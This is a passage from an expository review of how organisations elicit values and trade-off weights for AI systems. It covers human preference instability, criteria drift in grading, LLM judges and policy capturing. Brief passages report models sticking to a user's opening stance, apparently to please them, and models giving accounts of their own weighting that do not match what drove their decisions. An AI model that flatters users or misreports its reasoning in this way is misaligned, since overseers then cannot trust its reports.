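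A manager could do something similar with the two versions of the support assistant. In a direct comparison she might choose B because it makes fewer wrong promises, but name a higher price for A because it is easy to work out how much closed requests save in wages. If the company asks only which version she prefers, or only what price she would put on each, it won't find out that the other question would have favoured a different version.

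As the earlier example showed, people should change their weights when the range of a scale changes. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, varied the range of outcomes on the criteria and found that people adjusted their weights too little. Swing weighting shows people the range, but it works only if they take the range into account.

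### The same question on ten days

Both experiments changed the question, whereas Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked the same question on different days. They recruited 30 people for one study and 82 for another through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each participant completed up to ten sessions over two weeks, making 60 choices per session about which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. The first study described patients by the decades of life they would gain, their dependent children, how much they used to drink, and their serious crimes. The second used years of life gained, elderly dependents, time on the waiting list, expected working hours and obesity.

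Every session included the same six cases, once each in the first study and twice each in the second. Three were meant to be easy and three controversial. The researchers swapped the patients' positions and reordered the features to make participants less likely to recognise a case. They also included patients who would lose years of life from the transplant, and discarded any session in which a participant chose one of them. Many participants dropped out, and the analysis covers only those who gave at least 300 of the 600 answers, 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second.

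A participant's stability is the share of repetitions in which they chose the patient they picked more often. Someone who chose the same patient in eight of ten repetitions is 80 per cent stable. Stability cannot fall below 50 per cent, and someone who decided by coin toss over 20 repetitions would score about 59 per cent on average, so a figure in the eighties is less impressive than it looks.

In the second study, stability was between 99.0 and 99.6 per cent for the three uncontroversial cases and between 85.8 and 87.9 per cent for the three controversial ones. In the first study, only one of the cases meant to be controversial really divided the participants, and its stability was 89.7 per cent. In these four controversial cases, people therefore departed from their usual answer 10 to 14 per cent of the time, though the paper's abstract gives a wider range of 10 to 18 per cent. Some participants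 never changed their answer to a controversial case and others split their answers about evenly, but only five of the 52 never changed an answer in any of the six cases.

Haste does not seem to explain the changes. In the controversial cases of the second study, participants took longer over their unusual answers than over their usual ones, for example 13.7 seconds against 9.1 in one case. The number of differences between the patients doesn't explain much either, since one uncontroversial case differed on all five features and was still 99 per cent stable. The best predictor was how close the choice was by the participant's own standards. To measure this, Boerstler and colleagues estimated each person's weights with the Bradley-Terry model:

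log [P(A) / P(B)] = β₁(a₁ − b₁) + … + βₙ(aₙ − bₙ)

Here a and b are the two patients' values on each feature, and each β is the weight the participant gives that feature. This is the additive model with an element of chance. If the weighted differences add up to zero, the participant is equally likely to pick either patient. In the controversial cases, the size of this sum correlated with stability at 0.43. Part of the correlation may come from the method, because the answers used to estimate the weights included those to the repeated cases. If a participant wavered on a case, that would have brought the two patients' estimated scores closer together.

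The researchers also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Models from two sessions of the same person made the same prediction for about 80 per cent of the pairs, and models of two different people did so for about 74 per cent. These figures are not directly comparable, because the models of different people were fitted to all of each person's sessions, while the model of a single day was fitted to only about 60 answers. When the researchers generated answers from a perfectly consistent rule, the models for different sessions still agreed on only about 88 per cent of pairs. Much of the apparent inconsistency therefore comes from fitting models to few answers, though the gap between 80 and 88 per cent suggests that people did change how they decided.

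A deployer cannot assume that these percentages apply to the people it asks. The participants were paid members of the public, mostly in the United States, who had no stake in the decisions and presumably had never allocated an organ. Boerstler and colleagues note that doctors or kidney patients might change their answers more or less often, and for different reasons. A compliance officer who has handled refund disputes for years may have a settled rule and apply it every time, or may see more sides to each case and waver more. Deployers can probably still expect people to answer consistently when one option is clearly better by their own standards, and less consistently when none is. Most decisions that need value elicitation are of the second kind, because a company can drop a clearly worse option without asking anyone.

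### Professionals who scored an idea twice

*Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025) provides some evidence about professionals judging matters in their own field. In the study, 63 researchers at Duke University scored seven research ideas, six generated by AI and one taken from a recent paper by other scientists. After a median of 23 days, the researchers scored another set of seven that included the same human-written idea, which they had not been told would reappear.

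The two overall scores for the repeated idea had an intraclass correlation of 0.59, where 1 would mean everyone gave the same score both times. On the 0-to-10 scale, a change in an individual's score had to be about 4.4 points to clearly exceed measurement error. So expertise does not guarantee a steady score. The average score rose by 0.44 points, which was not statistically significant. Because the scores varied without clearly moving in one direction, the title's word "drifts" is too strong for the main result.

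The researchers' priorities seemed more stable than their scores. Zhang and colleagues inferred from the scores how much originality, clarity, feasibility and other qualities counted towards the overall verdict, and none of these weights changed significantly between rounds. The weights describe the whole group, though, so individual changes in opposite directions could have cancelled out. If the result holds for managers, a company can trust their stated priorities more than a single mark out of ten.

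Unsteady scores can also make a system seem to improve. Between the rounds, Zhang and colleagues tuned a language model to the first scores and used it to select the AI-generated ideas for the second round. These ideas scored 0.29 points higher than the earlier ones, but the repeated idea, which had not changed, gained 0.44 points. After subtracting each person's change on that idea, the gain became a loss of 0.16 points, with a confidence interval from −0.77 to 0.45. A telecom company that tunes its assistant to staff ratings in March and gets better ratings in April could be misled in the same way. Mixing a few March transcripts into the April batch would show whether the raters had become more generous.

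### Criteria that change during grading

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, observed people who were still deciding what a good output was. They built EvalGen, a tool that helps developers set up automatic checks of a language model's outputs. The tool suggests criteria, which the user can edit, and generates several candidate checks for each one, as program code or as instructions for an LLM judge. Meanwhile, the user grades a sample of outputs as good or bad, and the tool keeps the checks that best match these grades.

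Nine practitioners with experience of building such systems tried it for up to 40 minutes each. The standard task was to find up to three well-known people or things in each of 100 tweets and describe each in a sentence, without treating hashtags as names. The participants' criteria changed as they graded, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. Some wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and others reinterpreted existing ones. Two participants at first failed any output that listed something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most entries be proper nouns.

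Hashtags caused a similar problem. One participant didn't want the model to pick out Nike at all if the tweet contained "#Nike", while another only wanted the symbol removed. Their criteria had seemed the same at first, and EvalGen gave them the same check, which suited only one of them. A third participant, who was unsure about hashtags, said "I think it's hard to know until you see it".

These observations cause problems for the usual plan of fixing criteria before grading. People need criteria to grade with, but they discover some of their criteria only by grading. If they fix the list too early, it will leave out failures that nobody had imagined. If they change it halfway, the early and late grades will follow different standards, and a judge calibrated on all of them will learn a mixture. One participant twice failed an output they did not consider bad, to stay consistent with earlier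 grades, which makes the grades more reliable but less valid. Replacing the underlying model can start the process again, because a new model may fail in new ways.

Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would settle the criteria, since participants were adapting them to the outputs they saw. But sessions of 40 minutes can't show whether criteria settle after a month of use. The study also concerns criteria much more than objectives. Apart from one participant who switched to another task, everyone accepted that the system should extract names from tweets, and nobody had to ask whether the company needed that. One participant, however, had begun to form a trade-off rule. They wanted to accept occasional failures on some criteria but not on others, while the tool allowed only one tolerance for the whole set.

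The same paper compares EvalGen with SPADE, a system that chooses the criteria without human input. One task was to extract information from 84 medical conversations without revealing anyone's identity, and the other was to write descriptions of 100 Amazon products. The main measure was coverage, the share of bad outputs that the checks catch.

| | Medical: human criteria | Medical: automatic | Products: human criteria | Products: automatic |
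|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of checks | 3 | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Bad outputs caught | 33% | 33% | 73% | 49% |
| Good outputs wrongly failed | 10% | 10% | 39% | 39% |

For the product descriptions, human choice of criteria raised coverage from 49 to 73 per cent, or from about 24 to 36 of the 49 bad descriptions. In the medical task, it made no difference to coverage but needed fewer checks. The nine practitioners took no part in this test. The researchers chose the criteria and two of them graded the outputs, so the same team set the standard and decided which outputs were bad. The two systems also select their checks by different methods, which may account for some of the difference. The result is encouraging for human involvement, but the gain in coverage comes from a single task.

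### What later studies confirm and correct

In a small study reported in *MetricMate* (Gebreegziabher, Chiang and colleagues, 2025), six participants wrote criteria for a chatbot that takes down patients' details at a hospital. They revised these criteria as they read through 50 exchanges, much as the practitioners using EvalGen had done. One participant thought the chatbot should not waste time telling patients it was sorry they felt unwell, while two others counted this as empathy. Participants could easily spot a bad reply but found it much harder to explain what was wrong with it. One objected to the phrase "it sucks" and, after a pause, could say only that the replies "should not be like that". A questionnaire that asks managers for their criteria would miss anything they can recognise but not yet put into words.

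Changes in people's standards during grading aren't always improvements. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) describes evaluators who judged language models' answers over three rounds. Their judgements drifted, and they compressed several criteria into a few general impressions. They also tended to reward dense answers with many references, whether or not the references were credible or relevant. Even when they all gave the same score, they gave different reasons. A customer-support team that grades hundreds of transcripts could come to prefer long, confident replies without deciding that length matters.

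Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, offer the most useful correction, because they recorded people's criteria before and after showing them outputs. They compared criteria from experts, lay users and language models in nutrition and mathematics teaching. The experts were five registered dietitians and five maths teachers, and the ten lay users had previously received help from a dietitian or a tutor. For each of three requests, such as one for dietary advice for a person with Crohn's disease, participants wrote criteria for a good answer, then read three answers from language models and revised or added criteria. Five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did the same exercise.

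The experts added knowledge that was not in the request. One dietitian required that a recommended cereal have less than 20 per cent of the daily value for added sugar and at least 10 per cent for fibre. Another ruled out ketogenic diets and intermittent fasting. Lay users cared more about whether they could use the answer, and asked for clear ingredient lists, affordable food, plain language and bullet points. The language models mostly turned the request into a checklist, with criteria such as "The response correctly states the quadratic formula".

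Some criteria from people contradicted those from language models. A dietitian did not want the answer to mention the glycemic index, while a model's criterion required explaining it. A teacher wanted a hint to stop after the first step so that the student could try it, while a model's criterion required a breakdown of the next steps. These conflicts are about the purpose of the answer, not its accuracy. The teacher wanted the student to learn to solve equations, whereas the model's criterion fits the objective of solving this one. A company that lets a language model draft its criteria may therefore adopt an objective that no one there has chosen.

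People in all groups kept adding criteria after reading the answers, so the study confirms criteria drift. But the experts had stated much of their professional knowledge beforehand, and their later additions often concerned presentation. For instance, before seeing any answers, the dietitians wrote no criteria about whether an answer was understandable, but afterwards they wrote an average of 4.2. They also added criteria in response to errors. When an answer recommended paleo diets and carb cycling, one of them added a criterion against both, whereas the models did not flag the problem.

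The three sources also became more alike after reading the answers, because all began to write criteria for features the answers already had. Szymanski and colleagues ask how much of this is real drift and how much resembles overfitting, in which a machine-learning model fits its training examples too closely and does badly on new ones. If three answers all begin with a clear verdict, an evaluator may start to require one, even though nobody wanted it before. The risk is greater for language models, since a criterion derived from a flawed answer can make the flaw look like a requirement.

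Szymanski and colleagues therefore advise experts to write their criteria before seeing any outputs, and to review outputs later if resources allow. Lay users can contribute during usability tests, and language models can check that the criteria cover everything in the request. The advice is reasonable but untested, because the study did not measure whether any group's criteria lead to better evaluations. It also had no group that wrote criteria twice without seeing outputs in between, so some of the additions may come from having more time to think. This study and *MetricMate* share two authors, so their evidence is not fully independent.

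Together with the EvalGen study, these results support having a company's experts write down criteria in advance, provided the company treats the list as a draft. Whenever the list changes, somebody should regrade the earlier outputs and note which output prompted the change. The note also helps the next team that reuses the list to ask, as Chehbouni and colleagues advise, whether the context in which the criteria originated limits their use elsewhere.

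### Noise, hard cases or values still forming

If this instability is random noise around a settled preference, asking several times and taking the most frequent answer will reduce it. For example, if a manager gives her real preference 86 per cent of the time and her errors are independent, the majority of five answers will be right about 98 per cent of the time. The steady weights in Zhang and colleagues' study are consistent with this kind of noise. But repetition does not remove a consistent bias. In the betting experiments, the form of the question pushed people the same way each time, so averaging a thousand bids would give a very precise price that still contradicted their choices.

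Instability may instead mean that the case is hard. Someone who finds two patients equally deserving may pick one today and the other tomorrow without changing any principle. The link between close scores and wavering supports this reading. If it is right, repeating the question would help very little, because a person who leans towards one answer 55 per cent of the time will give it as the majority of five answers only about 59 per cent of the time. It would be better to let people say that they can't decide, and then ask what further fact would help. But the company can't simply leave out the close calls, because they reveal the most about where a person draws the line, as Boerstler and colleagues point out. The choice may also matter to the customers who will live with it, even if the manager is indifferent.

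The third possibility is that people are still forming their values. If so, the practitioners who relaxed their rule about proper nouns had learned something, and their later answers should count for more than their earlier ones. Averaging the two would mix a considered view with one the person has given up. This explanation fits the EvalGen study best, and it gives a deployer a reason to let people see examples, or discuss them in a workshop, before recording any weights. However, someone who has merely got used to a model's habits will also change their criteria, and may well describe the change as learning.

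The order of the answers would help to tell these readings apart, but the usual measure of stability ignores it. A participant who chose patient A in the first five sessions and patient B in the last five has a stability of 50 per cent, the same as one who alternated every day. The first pattern suggests a change of mind, and the second suggests a close call or noise. A company can track the order with little effort by dating its managers' answers, repeating a few old cases, and asking for a reason whenever an answer changes. If the compliance officer accepts a rate of wrong promises in June that was unacceptable in May, the officer may have learned how often call-centre staff make the same mistake, or may have stopped noticing wrong promises after reading 300 transcripts.

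## Experiments with language models used as judges

A company that uses an LLM judge gives it a rubric, a written list of criteria, but often doesn't specify what should happen when the criteria conflict. A person who can't decide between two replies may say so, or may answer differently next week, but an LLM judge usually gives a verdict anyway. Pan and colleagues studied how often judges commit silent value completion, which means naming a winner that the rubric doesn't determine and not stating the trade-off rule behind the verdict. The term describes only the verdict, not how the model reasoned or what it intended.

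### A conflict with exact scores

A judge might name the wrong winner because it misread an answer. To rule this out, Pan and colleagues built a test set, TradeoffBench, from small tasks that a program can mark, such as adding numbers or converting units. Each answer passes or fails five criteria: correctness, completeness, format, concision and the use of a required word. The set has 4,200 pairs of answers to 700 tasks. In 2,566 pairs, one answer passes every criterion the other passes and at least one more. In 289, both answers pass the same criteria, and in 1,345, each answer passes at least one criterion that the other fails.

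One of these conflicts comes from the question "Which number is larger: 66 or 11?" The rubric requires two supporting facts, the comparison itself and the gap of 55, and allows at most nine words. Both answers correctly give 66, in the right format and with the required word. Answer A includes both facts but ends in filler and runs to 19 words. Answer B has only six words but omits the gap. Subtracting B's marks from A's gives +1 for completeness, −1 for concision and 0 for everything else. Under the additive model, A's lead over B is therefore:

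V(A) − V(B) = w(completeness) − w(concision)

If completeness has a weight of 0.3 and concision 0.1, A wins by 0.2. If the weights are swapped, B wins by 0.2, and if they are equal, the answers tie. The rubric doesn't specify weights, so it allows all three results.

In the main experiment, Pan and colleagues gave the judges an explicit rule for such cases. A judge had to name a winner if one answer dominated, report equality if all the marks were the same, and otherwise return "underdetermined". The instructions banned weights, priorities and majority voting, so naming a winner in a conflict was a violation. The judges saw only a list showing which answer was better on each criterion, not the answers themselves.

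### Judges that count criteria

Six freely downloadable models, run without a reasoning step, judged every dominance and equality pair correctly. But they named a winner in 9 to 81 per cent of the 1,345 conflicts, depending on the model.

Some of these choices depended only on which answer came first. Pan and colleagues therefore swapped the answers and looked for cases where a model chose the same answer both times. They found 577 across the six models, and in every one the model chose the answer that was better on more criteria, although the instructions banned this. Many of the 577 involve the same conflicts, so they are not independent observations.

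Counting the criteria a reply meets gives each one equal weight, so the company's trade-offs depend on how it happens to divide up its list. Suppose the telecom company's rubric asks whether a reply greets the customer by name, apologises, sounds friendly, and offers a step that would fix the fault. A courteous reply that fixes nothing will beat a curt one that gets the line working by three to one. Many evaluators choose equal weights deliberately, and according to *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026), existing rubric-based judges typically combine their marks this way. Chehbouni and colleagues ask evaluators to write down how they compute the final score and why they report it that way, which might at least draw attention to the choice.

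Models that reason before answering follow the rule almost perfectly. Pan and colleagues tested three models on all 243 possible combinations of five marks, using both orders, three formats and three random seeds. The models named a winner in 2 of 9,720 judgements of conflicts with reasoning switched on, and in 2,075 of 9,720 with it switched off. However, the rule only tells a judge when to stop, so a judge that follows it perfectly leaves every conflict for the company to resolve.

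Companies more often supply criteria and ask which answer is better overall. To test this, Pan and colleagues showed the commercial model GPT-6.1 Sol the full text of 200 conflicting pairs, each in both orders, for 400 presentations in total. When the instructions included the rule, the model never named a winner. Without the rule, it could still answer "underdetermined" and explain why, but it named a winner in 176 presentations. In 52 of these it gave a reason for the trade-off, such as one answer meeting more criteria, and another five were ambiguous. In the remaining 119, or 29.8 per cent of the 400, it gave no such reason. Misreading explains little of this, because the model marked every criterion correctly in 153 of the 176.

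When each answer was better on one criterion, as in the example of 66 and 11, the model named a winner in only 5 per cent of presentations. It did so in 66 per cent when the criteria split two to one, and in 96 per cent when they split four to one. The comparison with the explicit rule is imperfect because that version also asked for a verdict without explanation. Pan and colleagues also chose the mix of conflicts themselves, so a support team can't use these percentages to estimate how often its own judge would name a winner when criteria conflict.

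Using human evaluators would not remove the problem. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) examined two datasets of human preferences and found that annotators had too much latitude when principles conflicted and often used it arbitrarily. Pan and colleagues found a clear example in MultiPref, a dataset in which four people compare each pair of answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, then choose an overall winner. In 23 pairs, all four agreed which answer was better on each criterion, but the criteria conflicted. In seven of these pairs, some raters chose one answer overall and others chose the other. This never happened in the 50 pairs where all four agreed on each criterion and the criteria did not conflict.

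### The weights that come with a judge

LLM judges also differ from one another in what they prioritise. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 LLM judges compare about 50,000 pairs of responses, both overall and on 87 attributes such as clarity and level of detail. When two judges chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9 per cent of the attribute comparisons in which both gave a definite answer. For example, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over two home-workout plans, but all 19 found one plan more specific, and all 18 with a consistent view on insight found the other more insightful.

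Cao and colleagues then estimated how much each attribute counted towards each judge's choices. The weights were stable for each judge but differed considerably from one judge to another. Compared with correctness, Gemma-3-27B gave more weight to empathy and Gemma-4-31B gave more weight to following instructions. A company that replaces its judge with a newer model may therefore change its trade-off rule without noticing. Weights don't explain all the disagreement, however. When judges chose different winners, they agreed on factual accuracy, one of the attributes that matter most, in only 64.2 per cent of comparisons.

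A deployer can set the weights itself, outside the judge. Cao and colleagues kept each judge's attribute comparisons and fitted new weights to reference labels, which record the preferred response in each pair. Average agreement with these labels rose from 66.5 to 72.0 per cent, and all 21 judges improved. The method still needs somebody to supply the labels, and the choice of labels matters because longer responses tended to win in one reference dataset and lose in another.

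A company might ask a language model to supply the missing rule, but the answer may depend on how the questioning begins. In *AI Alignment Via Power-Mean Elicitation*, Becquey, Cousins and colleagues (2026) gave four models a series of choices about disaster relief, in which different groups suffer different losses. They assumed that a model ranks outcomes by a formula like Foster and Rawski's, but with losses in place of welfare, and used the choices to find the formula's exponent, p. At p = 1 only the average loss counts, and as p grows, the ranking depends more on the loss to the worst-off group.

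Suppose there are two equally large groups of broadband customers, and either both wait five hours, or one waits one hour and the other eight. At p = 1 the unequal outcome is better, because the average wait is 4.5 hours rather than five. At a very high p the equal outcome is better, because nobody waits eight hours. When the search started at p = 1, all four models ended up close to minimising the average. When it started at the other extreme, they tended to favour the worst-off. Becquey and colleagues suggest that the models stick to the position in the opening questions, perhaps because they try to please the user.

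Disagreement between models can still reveal gaps in a set of instructions. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) describes a test of twelve models on more than 300,000 scenarios in which values conflict. Where the models disagreed strongly, their responses violated the written rules for model behaviour 5 to 13 times as often, and many of these cases exposed contradictions or gaps in the rules. A telecom company could run several judges on the same transcripts and clarify its rubric wherever they disagree. Agreement is less informative, since the judges may all be counting criteria.

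### Three separate checks

Pan and colleagues propose that evaluators check separately whether the specification supports a verdict, whether anyone declared any further trade-off, and whether the verdict matches what the intended people think.

A specification supports a verdict if the same option wins under every weighting it allows. A company can therefore use sensitivity analysis to test its rubric. If the telecom managers agree only that the weight on closure lies between 0.3 and 0.6, their specification supports neither version of the support assistant, but a range from 0.5 to 0.6 supports version A. An ordinary program can run this test, so the company doesn't have to trust the judge to follow a rule.

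Narrowing the range adds a premise, and the company should record it. Pan and colleagues measured this effect on HUMAINE, a dataset in which people compare AI systems on four criteria and name an overall winner. Dominance alone decided 78.0 per cent of 30,425 comparisons. Declaring that each criterion has a weight between 0.2 and 0.4 decided another 756, or 2.5 percentage points. Where the person had named a winner, these new decisions contradicted that choice 3.9 per cent of the time, compared with 0.9 per cent for dominance. A declared range can also protect a particular value. When they allowed the criterion for trust, ethics and safety a weight of up to 0.55, the 238 cases in which it alone opposed the majority became undecided again.

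An experiment without an LLM judge shows most clearly why agreement with people needs to be checked. Pan and colleagues returned to MultiPref and used only the dominance rule. When they applied it to a person's own marks, the result contradicted that person's overall choice in 16 of 2,707 cases, or 0.6 per cent. When they replaced those marks with the average of the other three raters' marks, it did so in 780 of the same cases, or 28.8 per cent. A follow-up test with a single other rater's marks gave a similar result, so averaging did not cause the increase. The 0.6 per cent may be artificially low, because people who already prefer one answer may mark it higher on every criterion. Still, the finance officer's marks would be a poor substitute for the compliance officer's, even if the two had agreed on a trade-off rule.

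This seems to conflict with the broad agreement on attributes that Cao and colleagues found, including in a small study with seven human raters. The results probably differ because "helpfulness" is much broader than "specificity", so raters can build their own priorities into the mark. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) makes a similar point about OpenAI's proposed rubric for detecting political bias, in which a judge must choose one meaning for terms such as "legitimate viewpoints". That choice can hide a conflict completely. When Pan and colleagues showed GPT-6.1 Sol the 23 MultiPref conflicts and the explicit rule, it still named a winner in 16 of 45 valid presentations. It followed the rule each time, but its own marks in those 16 contained no conflict.

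The three checks assume that gains on one criterion can make up for losses on another, so strict limits need separate rules. The checks also don't help a company decide which range of weights to declare. One way to find a range is to look at people's past choices. Pan and colleagues tried this with 80 MultiPref raters, using up to four earlier conflicts per rater to work out which weights fitted that person's choices. No weights fitted the choices of two raters. Applying the other raters' weights to later comparisons produced 110 extra decisions. The rater had a clear preference in 106 of these, and 16 of the decisions (15 per cent) contradicted it. A few past choices therefore give some information about a person's weights, but they predict the next conflict much less reliably than dominance does.

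### Recovering an organisation's weights from its decisions

Organisations have far more past decisions than any single rater. Weller and Barkett (2026), in *Whose Alignment?*, use these to estimate an organisation's implicit weights, a method known as policy capturing that psychologists developed to study expert judgement. The researcher describes every past case by the same list of features and fits a regression, which estimates how much each feature raised or lowered the chance of a particular decision. A language model then decides the same cases, and a second regression estimates its weights. The researcher compares the two sets of weights by their cosine similarity:

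similarity = (β_org · β_model) / (‖β_org‖ ‖β_model‖)

Each β is a list of weights. The result is 1 if the organisation and the model give the features the same relative weights, 0 if their weights are unrelated, and negative if their weights tend to be opposed.

Weller and Barkett first applied the method to 1,000 decisions of the European Court of Human Rights on the right to a fair trial, described by 45 yes-or-no features. Across ten models, similarity to the court ranged from −0.21 for GPT-5.4-nano to 0.84 for GPT-5.4-mini, and neither price nor general benchmark results predicted it. They then described the court's weights in the instructions by calling features strong, moderate or weak indicators, which raised GPT-5.4-nano to about 0.70 and significantly improved two other models. So a deployer may be able to get a model to apply a trade-off rule by writing it down, at least when the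 rule rests on published law. However, the estimated weights describe the court only partially, because they predict its decisions only moderately well.

Two decision-makers can also reach the same conclusions by different policies. Suppose that a bank's long-employed applicants nearly always own their homes. A model that judges applicants only by home ownership will match a bank that judges them only by length of employment, until a long-employed tenant applies. Weller and Barkett looked for such differences by giving five models a well-known set of 1,000 German consumer credit cases. On a sample with equal numbers of good and bad risks, Grok 4.1 Fast was right in 48.8 per cent of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 48.3 per cent. But Grok classed 37.5 per cent of the applicants as good risks, while GPT-5.4-mini classed 68 per cent as good.

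The two models would treat applicants very differently, although their accuracy figures don't show it. But neither model did better than a coin toss, so the comparison doesn't show that a competent model can reach the right decisions using a policy unlike the bank's. In the court cases, accuracy rose with similarity (a correlation of 0.85), and counting correct decisions would have identified most of the badly aligned models. The evidence from the credit cases is unclear. Weller and Barkett give the correlation as 0.15 in the abstract on the conference website and 0.77 in the full paper, but they attribute the 0.77 to a single model, without which the correlation falls to 0.36.

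A model's account of its own weighting is not a reliable alternative. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated an applicant's status as a foreign worker as highly important in 56.8 per cent of cases, although the models' decisions generally relied less on this and other protected attributes than the bank's did. Similarly, the trade-off a judge declares may not be the one that determined its verdict, which is another reason to calculate the verdict outside the judge.

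### Mistakes and constraints in the record

The credit cases also show why a company shouldn't simply adopt the weights it recovers. The bank's policy gave a relative weight of 0.16 to sex and marital status and 0.13 to foreign-worker status, about as much as to housing (0.16) or length of employment (0.17). A model that copied this policy perfectly would copy any discrimination in it. When Weller and Barkett described the bank's weights to the models, the models relied more on the applicant's bank account and the length of the loan, but no more on the protected attributes. They can't tell whether this reflects training against discrimination or a more general difficulty in adopting a stated policy. Weller and Barkett also treat the labels "good" and "bad" as the bank's decisions, but the labels may instead record who repaid, in which case the estimated weights describe the borrowers and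 not the bank's policy.

A telecom company that applied policy capturing to its call-centre records would run into similar problems. Suppose staff rarely sent a technician, and the regression gives little weight to whether the customer's line works again. The company may have cared little about repairs, but it may also have had too few technicians, or its staff may have failed to recognise faults in the street cabinet. The records would look the same in each case, so an assistant trained on them would rarely send a technician either, even if the cause had been a shortage or a mistake rather than a policy.

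Weller and Barkett's weights depend on how much each feature varies between cases, just as weights in the additive model depend on the range of the scale, so they may barely reflect a rule that everyone obeys. If staff almost never promised a refund outside the contract, the regression will provide little evidence that the company cares about such promises, even though the compliance officer considers the ban on them the most important rule. Pooling different people's decisions also distorts the weights. If the head of operations and the compliance officer each decided half the cases, the estimated weights may lie between theirs and describe a policy that neither of them follows.

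Past decisions are more useful as a source of questions. Weller and Barkett note that an organisation could align a model with its historical practice, its stated ethical commitments or current regulation, and that policy capturing can reveal where these differ. The telecom company could show its managers the low weight on repairs and ask whether it reflects a choice, a shortage or a mistake. It could also have staff record which options were unavailable when they closed a request, so that next year's data would distinguish customers who didn't need a technician from those who couldn't get one.

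## Field studies of how organisations set an objective

An organisation's records show what it decided, but seldom how it chose one aim over another. To find out, researchers have to sit in on the meetings or interview the people who were there. For *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (2019), Passi and Barocas did both, following one project from the first discussions until the company abandoned it.

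### A company that wanted better leads

From June to November 2017, one of the two researchers worked as a data scientist at a large American e-commerce and media company they call DataVector. The researcher took part in many of the team's projects, conducted more than 50 interviews with data scientists, managers, analysts and executives, and wrote over 400 pages of field notes.

The project concerned a subsidiary, CarCorp, which sold car dealers "leads", the details of people who needed a loan to buy a car but had bad credit or little credit history. Brian, CarCorp's project manager, wanted to improve the leads so that dealers would keep paying for them.

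The staff had different ideas of what made a good lead. Some considered the applicant's salary, while others considered whether the dealer had the car the applicant wanted. They all agreed that a good lead brought the dealer business. Ron, a business analyst, described the question as how likely somebody was to buy a car or be able to finance one. The team soon dropped the likelihood of buying and equated quality with "financeability", meaning that the dealer could get the person a loan. The business team chose a definition that everybody could accept, though nothing in the data required it.

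Dealers approved loans by different rules, so a lead that suited one dealer could be useless to another. The team planned to send each lead to the dealer most likely to finance it. The model needed a target variable, the quantity it learns to predict, and the obvious choice was the dealers' past decisions. CarCorp processed close to two million leads in 2017 alone, but few dealers told it which ones they had approved, and they had little reason to. The data scientists said they could not match leads to dealers without this information, and advised the business team to invest in collecting it.

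In the meantime, both teams looked for a substitute in the data they already had and settled on credit scores. Ron explained that two applicants with the same age, income and housing costs could have very different scores, so a dealer could finance one but not the other. A dealer who received only applicants they couldn't finance would probably cancel. This was the one substitution that missing data forced, at least for a company that wanted a model soon. CarCorp might have kept its original target if it had been willing to wait or to pay dealers for feedback.

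Credit scores were also hard to get. American law barred CarCorp from obtaining exact scores from credit bureaus without applicants' explicit consent, and applicants had no reason to consent because CarCorp made no lending decisions. For about a tenth of its leads, CarCorp had a score range, such as 476 to 525, from either lending agencies or affiliated firms that asked applicants for their scores. Adding these ranges improved the company's predictions of who could get a loan, so the business team asked the data scientists to predict the range for everyone else.

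The suppliers divided the scale differently: one might use 451 to 500 and 501 to 550, and another 476 to 525 and 526 to 575. While Alex, a data scientist, was trying to reconcile the ranges, the business analysts suggested considering only whether a score was above 500. According to market analysis and word of mouth in the trade, a score above 500 made a loan much more likely. Alex could then put the ranges 376 to 425 and 401 to 450 in the same class and ignore the overlap. This last substitution was mostly a convenience, although it had some evidence behind it. The team had begun by asking which leads were good for a dealer, and was now asking which people had a credit score above 500.

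### Why the model failed, and how the staff explained it

The shortcut removed the overlaps far from 500 but left the one from 476 to 525, a range with 25 scores above 500 and 25 at or below it. Many leads fell into this range, and CarCorp could not tell from its records which class they belonged to. Predictions would have been most useful for these leads, because the company wanted to find people just above 500. Alex tried many ways of separating the two classes, but his models did only slightly better than chance.

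Alex also thought the company lacked other information about the applicants. The team tried free tax data for each postal area, including incomes and housing affordability, but saw no improvement. Experian, a credit bureau, sold more detailed data, but Alex could not tell whether it would help until the company had bought it, and the company decided not to buy it. The company halted the project two months later.

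Alex blamed the data. Ron thought the business team had perhaps expected magic, and that the problem was too hard. Nearly everyone who came to CarCorp had already struggled to get a loan, so the model had to distinguish between kinds of bad credit. He said there are thousands of reasons for bad credit, such as gambling, divorce or an unstable income in the past, and that the company could not record them.

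Ron convincingly explains why a model cannot easily tell a score of 490 from one of 510. But the project had set out to send dealers better leads, and predicting credit scores was only the last of several substitutes for that goal. As Passi and Barocas point out, Ron described the failure in terms of this final version of the problem. How staff describe a failure affects what the company learns from it. Staff who ask why they couldn't predict credit scores will probably conclude that they need better data about applicants, while asking why they couldn't send dealers better leads may also lead them to consider offering dealers a discount in return for their loan decisions.

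The choice of target also mattered to applicants, because each target favours some of them over others. Under the original plan, each applicant had at least some chance of reaching a dealer, including dealers who had lent to people with scores below 500. With the cut-off, applicants scoring below 500 might not reach any dealer, however accurate the model was. Passi and Barocas do not conclude that the original plan was fairer, because it would have reproduced the dealers' existing preferences, including any prejudice. A cut-off might have introduced dealers to applicants they usually overlooked, though nobody tested this.

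CarCorp's staff did not explicitly debate any of this. They discussed what data they had, what more data would cost, and whether the model worked. Passi and Barocas conclude that people negotiate an objective while they work on it, and rarely with moral questions in mind. They also quote a 2017 white paper, which Barocas co-wrote, on why such choices tend to last: teams make many of them quickly, before anyone knows whether the project will succeed, and rarely revisit them.

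The case is limited evidence. Passi and Barocas chose it because the work of defining the problem was especially visible in it. They say they saw similar dynamics in several other projects but don't describe them. The company halted the project, so nobody knows whether a lawyer or manager would have raised the applicants' interests before launch.

### Targets that move towards what a model can predict

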